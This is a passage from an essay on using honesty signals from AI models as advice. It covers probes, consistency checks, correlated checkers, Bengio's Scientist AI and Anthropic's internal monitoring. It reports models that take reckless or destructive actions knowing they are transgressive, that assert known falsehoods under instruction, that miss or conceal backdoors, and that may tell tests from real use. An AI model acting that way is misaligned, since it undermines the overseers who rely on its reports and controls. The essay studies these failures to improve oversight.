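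Fitting a new probe for each situation can also mislead, by making it look as if a change of wording has drastically changed what the model represents. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 versions of an instruction to lie and fitted a new probe for each, again using only conversations with allies. The probes' AUROCs on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, but a single probe, fitted under another version and left unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. Fixed probes can fail too. When some were moved from the game with a stated bit to the one where the model had to infer it, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282.

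Even a probe that still ranks statements correctly may need a new threshold. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe before training and applied it unchanged to ten models that had learned to bluff on the logic puzzles. It still separated the two kinds of puzzle, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But the scores had shifted, and at the original threshold the probe's output matched the bluff on 55% to 98% of the puzzles where bluffing was possible. To set a new threshold, developers need examples where they know the trained model's answer is false. Planted backdoors held out of training would work, as long as the trained model denies them.

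## Using the answers as advice, with cross-checks

A signal that fails as a training target might still be good enough for an oracle, whose answers people treat only as advice. How well this works depends on how much people can learn by asking whether statements are true, and on how often they fail to notice a wrong answer.

### Whether honesty covers the other abilities

We can check safety, instruction following and code security by asking whether certain statements are true. If T(s) is the probability that an honest model gives to a statement s, then T("this action endangers people") is a safety check, so we don't have to elicit safety separately. Burns and colleagues call a concept like T "alignment-complete". The phrase echoes computer science, where solving a "complete" problem would solve every other problem in its class.

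The argument holds, but people still have to choose s. Suppose an engineer asks whether the million lines contain a backdoor, and the model honestly answers that they don't. The program also sends every customer's records to an outside company, through a feature described on page 900 of its documentation. That isn't a backdoor, so the answer was correct. A safety model trained on many kinds of danger might still have flagged the feature.

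The engineer could ask whether a broader statement is true, such as "I would still install this program if I knew everything the model knows about it". This statement covers the customer records, but it is a prediction about what a person would decide in a situation that will never arise, and nobody can supply the labels for hard cases.

Statements such as "this action endangers people" also involve value judgements. A model can honestly estimate the probability that an action will kill somebody within a year, but society has to choose how much risk to accept, as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told 80,000 Hours. Separating the factual question from the judgement before asking is safer, because the methods that Canavan and colleagues tested gave confident scores to political opinions too.

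A true answer can also mislead, as when a model that has found a backdoor mentions only the tests that the program passed. Asking for the probability that a specific statement is true prevents most of this, but not when the answer itself changes the facts. Bengio's example is an election in which voters trust an AI system so much that they elect whoever it names. "Candidate A will win" and "Candidate B will win" would each come true if the system announced it, so an honest system could announce either.

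### Consulting as a form of selection

Whenever people use an oracle to decide which of many proposals to keep, they select for its mistakes, even if they don't train another model on its answers.

Suppose a company collects 1,000 proposals for making a stronger model safe, of which 10 are sound, and asks an honesty model whether each one would work. The honesty model passes 95% of the sound proposals and 2% of the unsound ones, so on average 9.5 sound and 19.8 unsound proposals pass. Its answers are correct for about 98% of the proposals, but only about a third of the roughly 29 that pass are sound.

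The odds that a passed proposal is sound are the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of the two pass rates:

(10 / 990) × (0.95 / 0.02) ≈ 0.48, or about 1 to 2.

| Change to the example | Sound proposals passed | Unsound proposals passed | Share sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| The checker passes every sound proposal | 10 | 19.8 | 34% |
| It passes 1% of unsound proposals | 9.5 | 9.9 | 49% |
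| It passes 0.1% of unsound proposals | 9.5 | 1.0 | 91% |
| 100 of the 1,000 proposals are sound | 95 | 18 | 84% |
| There are 10,000 proposals, still with 10 sound ones | 9.5 | 199.8 | 5% |
| A second checker with the same rates makes independent mistakes | 9.0 | 0.4 | 96% |
| A second checker shares half of the first one's wrong passes | 9.0 | 10.1 | 47% |

Better proposals, or a checker that passes fewer unsound ones, would greatly increase the share of passed proposals that are sound, but recognising more of the sound ones would hardly change it. For 95% of the passed proposals to be sound, a single checker could pass only about one in 2,000 of the unsound proposals. To be 95% confident that it was that good, people would have to watch it reject about 6,000 proposals they knew to be unsound, without a mistake.

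If none of the 1,000 proposals is sound, about 20 still pass, and the company gets a list that looks much like the others.

A list on which a third of the proposals are sound is still very useful if experts can identify the sound ones by studying them, because they have 29 to study instead of 1,000. The list is dangerous if they can't, or if they adopt the first one that passes. So advice works best where people could have checked the answer themselves with enough time, but the proposal was mainly meant for cases where they couldn't.

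The pass rates also have to stay the same while people use the checker. Suppose the company sends rejected proposals back for revision, up to five attempts each, and every attempt on an unsound proposal has an independent 2% chance of passing. About 95 unsound proposals eventually pass, and only about 10% of the final list is sound. A model that learned from the rejections would get unsound proposals through more than 2% of the time. Bengio calls the completely adversarial case "hopeless", because no guardrail is perfect and a system trained to get past one can find the cases it misses.

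### Comparing the model's answers

In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Jan Leike describes many alignment techniques as ways of checking a model's claims against one another. People can split a task into parts and compare the combined result with the model's answer to the whole task. They can reword a question and put it to a copy of the model that hasn't seen the first version. They can also compare the model's claims with what they know about its internals. Leike reasons that a model that passes enough of these checks either tells the truth or is "an incredibly consistent liar", and that with each new check, a liar would have to be more capable.

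This is a good argument about liars, but a model that reports what reviewers would conclude doesn't need to invent anything. If an expert reviewer would miss the backdoor, that reviewer would also call the program safe to run and say it does what the user asked. Eliciting these related concepts separately, as Burns and colleagues suggest, would then produce several matching wrong answers.

Consistency checks can sometimes catch this kind of model, because people's opinions are often inconsistent. Reviewers might be 99.9% sure that each of 1,000 files is clean and 95% sure that the whole program is. If the files are independent, the first figure implies only a 37% chance that they are all clean. A model that copied both opinions would fail the check. But a model that imitated a reviewer who does the arithmetic would pass.

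Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, measured how consistent seven current models are. The test was the law of total probability,

P(X) = Σ P(z) · P(X | z),

where z stands for the possible states of something the model has to infer. Suppose a model gives a 10% probability that the program has a backdoor. In separate conversations it gives a 20% probability that one contributor worked for an attacker, a 60% probability of a backdoor if so, and 5% if not. Those three answers imply 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 16%, so the four answers can't all be right.

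Potash's questions came with records such as an inspection log or a news source's track record, and each had an exact answer. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent, with direct answers that differed from the implied ones by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. Nearly all the models passed simpler checks, such as whether the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. Those checks, which contrast-consistent search relies on, are therefore unlikely to expose much in a current model.

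Inconsistency helped identify bad answers. Potash measured the gaps between direct and implied answers on the logit scale, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near a probability of 50%. When the gap was above 0.5, the direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the gap was at most 0.1. Some of this is arithmetic, since two estimates that are far apart can't both be near the truth. An inconsistency also doesn't show which estimate to trust. The implied answer was usually better than the direct one for Gemini 3.8 Flash but usually worse for Claude Haiku 5.5.

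Even consistent answers could be wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol's average error was 0.34, more than four times its average inconsistency of 0.08. Rewording a question and averaging the answers also has limits. Gemini and GLM 5.3 were equally inconsistent on average, but much more of Gemini's inconsistency persisted across three wordings, so averaging would not remove it.

### Checks that share a mistake

The last two rows of the table differ only in whether the checkers make the same mistakes. When they share half of the wrong passes, fewer than half of the proposals on the list are sound, and a third checker with the same blind spot would slightly lower that fraction by rejecting a few more sound proposals. Burns and colleagues warn that alignment plans that look different often depend on heavily correlated assumptions.

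A company might check the million lines of code with a fine-tuned model, a probe and a model trained by a weak-to-strong method. If the same reviewers labelled all the training data, and they never notice backdoors that open on a particular date, all three methods may miss those backdoors. Different labels would help more than a fourth method trained on the same ones. One checker could learn from planted backdoors that the reviewers missed, and another could try to break into the running program.

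Developers may have to choose between a more capable checker and a more independent one. In an interview with Bengio, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours said Anthropic used its Mythos model to monitor itself because Mythos was more capable than the alternatives. He asked why anyone who doesn't trust a model would trust it to monitor itself. In the example, a weaker but fully independent second checker that passed 10% of unsound proposals would produce a list that was 82% sound, compared with 47% for the equally capable checker that shares half of the first one's mistakes.

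### Abstaining when unsure

A model that can decline to answer should make fewer mistakes on the questions it answers. Suppose the original checker now passes only proposals it is very confident about, including 60% of the sound ones. If it was unsure about most of the unsound proposals it used to pass, it might now pass 0.1% of the unsound ones, and 86% of the list would be sound. If it was confident about all of them, the same 19.8 unsound proposals would pass alongside 6 sound ones, and the sound share would fall to 23%.

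Systematic mistakes are often made with confidence. Reviewers who find no backdoor, for example, tend to conclude that there is none. Abstention therefore works best against errors caused by gaps in the model's own knowledge. Abstaining on every hard question would make the model safe to consult but not very useful.

### Scientist AI

These safeguards are meant to catch wrong answers from a model trained in the usual way. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) instead proposes training a different kind of system, a "Scientist AI" that would explain human behaviour rather than imitate it and would have no goals of its own. It could also be used as a guardrail to block dangerous actions by AI agents.

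Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, developed the idea into a formal design. At its centre is a Predictor that takes a statement and gives a probability that it is true. Training pushes this probability towards the Bayesian posterior,

Pₙ(statement) = P₀(statement | Dₙ),

which is what someone with the initial beliefs P₀ should believe after learning the dataset Dₙ.

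Before training, software writes measurements, program outputs and proven theorems as statements of fact. It records nearly everything else as a claim somebody made, with its source and date. When the Predictor learns to explain why a reviewer wrote "this program contains no backdoor", one possible explanation it has to consider is that the program really contains none.

Suppose 5% of programs have backdoors, and a reviewer approves 99% of clean programs and 80% of those with backdoors. A model predicting whether the reviewer will approve a program would put the probability at 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.80, or about 98%. Someone who hears only that answer might feel safe. But once the reviewer has approved a program, the probability that it has a backdoor is 0.04 / 0.98, or about 4%, barely below the original 5%. The two forms of data are meant to let people ask how likely a backdoor is and be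 sure they aren't getting the probability of approval instead.

Bengio and colleagues call the other main requirement consequence-invariance. Training may reward the Predictor for explaining a fixed set of past data, but never for what happens after somebody acts on its answers. The Predictor can forecast the effects of an answer without having an incentive to bring them about.

A separate program decides whether to release each answer. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build the system, gives an example in *The Case for Scientist AI*. A user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, then a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. That 30% is far above any reasonable threshold, so the user gets only the word "noprediction".

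*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that advice can be dangerous even from a system that has no goals. If asked how to cure cancer, the system might honestly describe a plan that includes building an AI agent to do the work. The guardrail is supposed to withhold such answers, but it relies on the Predictor's estimate of harm, so it can fail when that estimate is wrong.

Bengio and colleagues' main theorem is about a Predictor that becomes dangerous through hidden goals:

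probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

The theorem groups possible Predictors by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion. The argument for a tiny R is that serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates of risk, and the argument for a small C is that nothing in training rewards such coordination. The paper doesn't measure either number for a real system, and the theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

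### Whether Scientist AI still depends on a grader

One objection is that this system, too, has to learn what "true" means from answers that somebody has marked as true. Bengio agrees that verified statements are essential, but he told 80,000 Hours that their main purpose is to teach the system the form in which to state facts, so that people can later use the same form to ask about psychology or politics.

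Many of these labels would come from running programs and checking proofs by computer, so they would contain fewer human errors than reviewers' opinions. But running a program can't prove that it has no backdoor, so on that question the data would mostly contain reviewers' claims. The factual form might come to mean "true" or "what a careful verification process would accept", and both readings fit every verified statement. Friedl and colleagues therefore write that their results also apply to Scientist AI.

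Bengio and colleagues reply that facts explain the data better than imitation does, because one fact about the shape of the Earth helps to explain millions of documents, while imitation needs a separate account of each kind of writer. Training also penalises explanations that contradict one another. Truth therefore has an advantage that it lacks in ordinary training on labels, so the method may favour honest reporters over simulators, which would break a condition of Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem. But the advantage is smallest for facts that have left no trace in the data. A backdoor that nobody has noticed doesn't help to explain anything people have written, so the Predictor would have to find it by reasoning about the code. Bengio and colleagues assume that factual explanations will win and that the factual form will carry over to new subjects, and they leave both assumptions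 for experiments to test.

They also acknowledge that they haven't fully solved eliciting latent knowledge, because the Predictor might know things it can't put into sentences. The summary of a talk by Bengio in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* describes the modest hope that the system won't lie, even though it may withhold knowledge.

The evidence so far is theoretical. According to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), the governments of Canada and Germany have given LawZero CAN$300 million. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026) reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The mathematical guarantees require training from scratch, so an early version made by fine-tuning an existing model would lack them. Potash's results show that models are already fairly consistent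 without such training, and the early version would have to improve on that too.

### How Anthropic uses internal readings

Developers already examine models' internals when they assess them for release, but mostly for purposes other than checking whether a given statement is true. Anthropic publishes its assessments in reports called system cards. The honesty section of one card covers invented facts, questions with false premises and the MASK benchmark, all of which test what the model writes. The work on the model's internals is in a separate section.

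Researchers can use that work to judge whether a model knows it is misbehaving. In its 2026 card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internals indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods used on the earlier Mythos Preview, describes how Anthropic trained a second network to break activations down into recognisable concepts, including "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "rootkit/backdoor". An engineer could use the "rootkit/backdoor" concept to find where a model is thinking about backdoors, but a model also thinks about them when it concludes that there are none.

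Such readings can be ambiguous in other ways. Another Anthropic card describes using internal monitoring to follow up cases of deception by omission, and has a separate section on the model's "internal conflation of roleplay with deception". Behavioural tests are still informative alongside internal readings. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often obeyed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. Anyone who consults a model about a program should therefore know who wrote the model's instructions.

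Anthropic also looks for signs that a model can detect when it is being tested. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use, though this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. If those effects grew, a model could answer honestly about every backdoor that engineers planted as a test but not about a real one.
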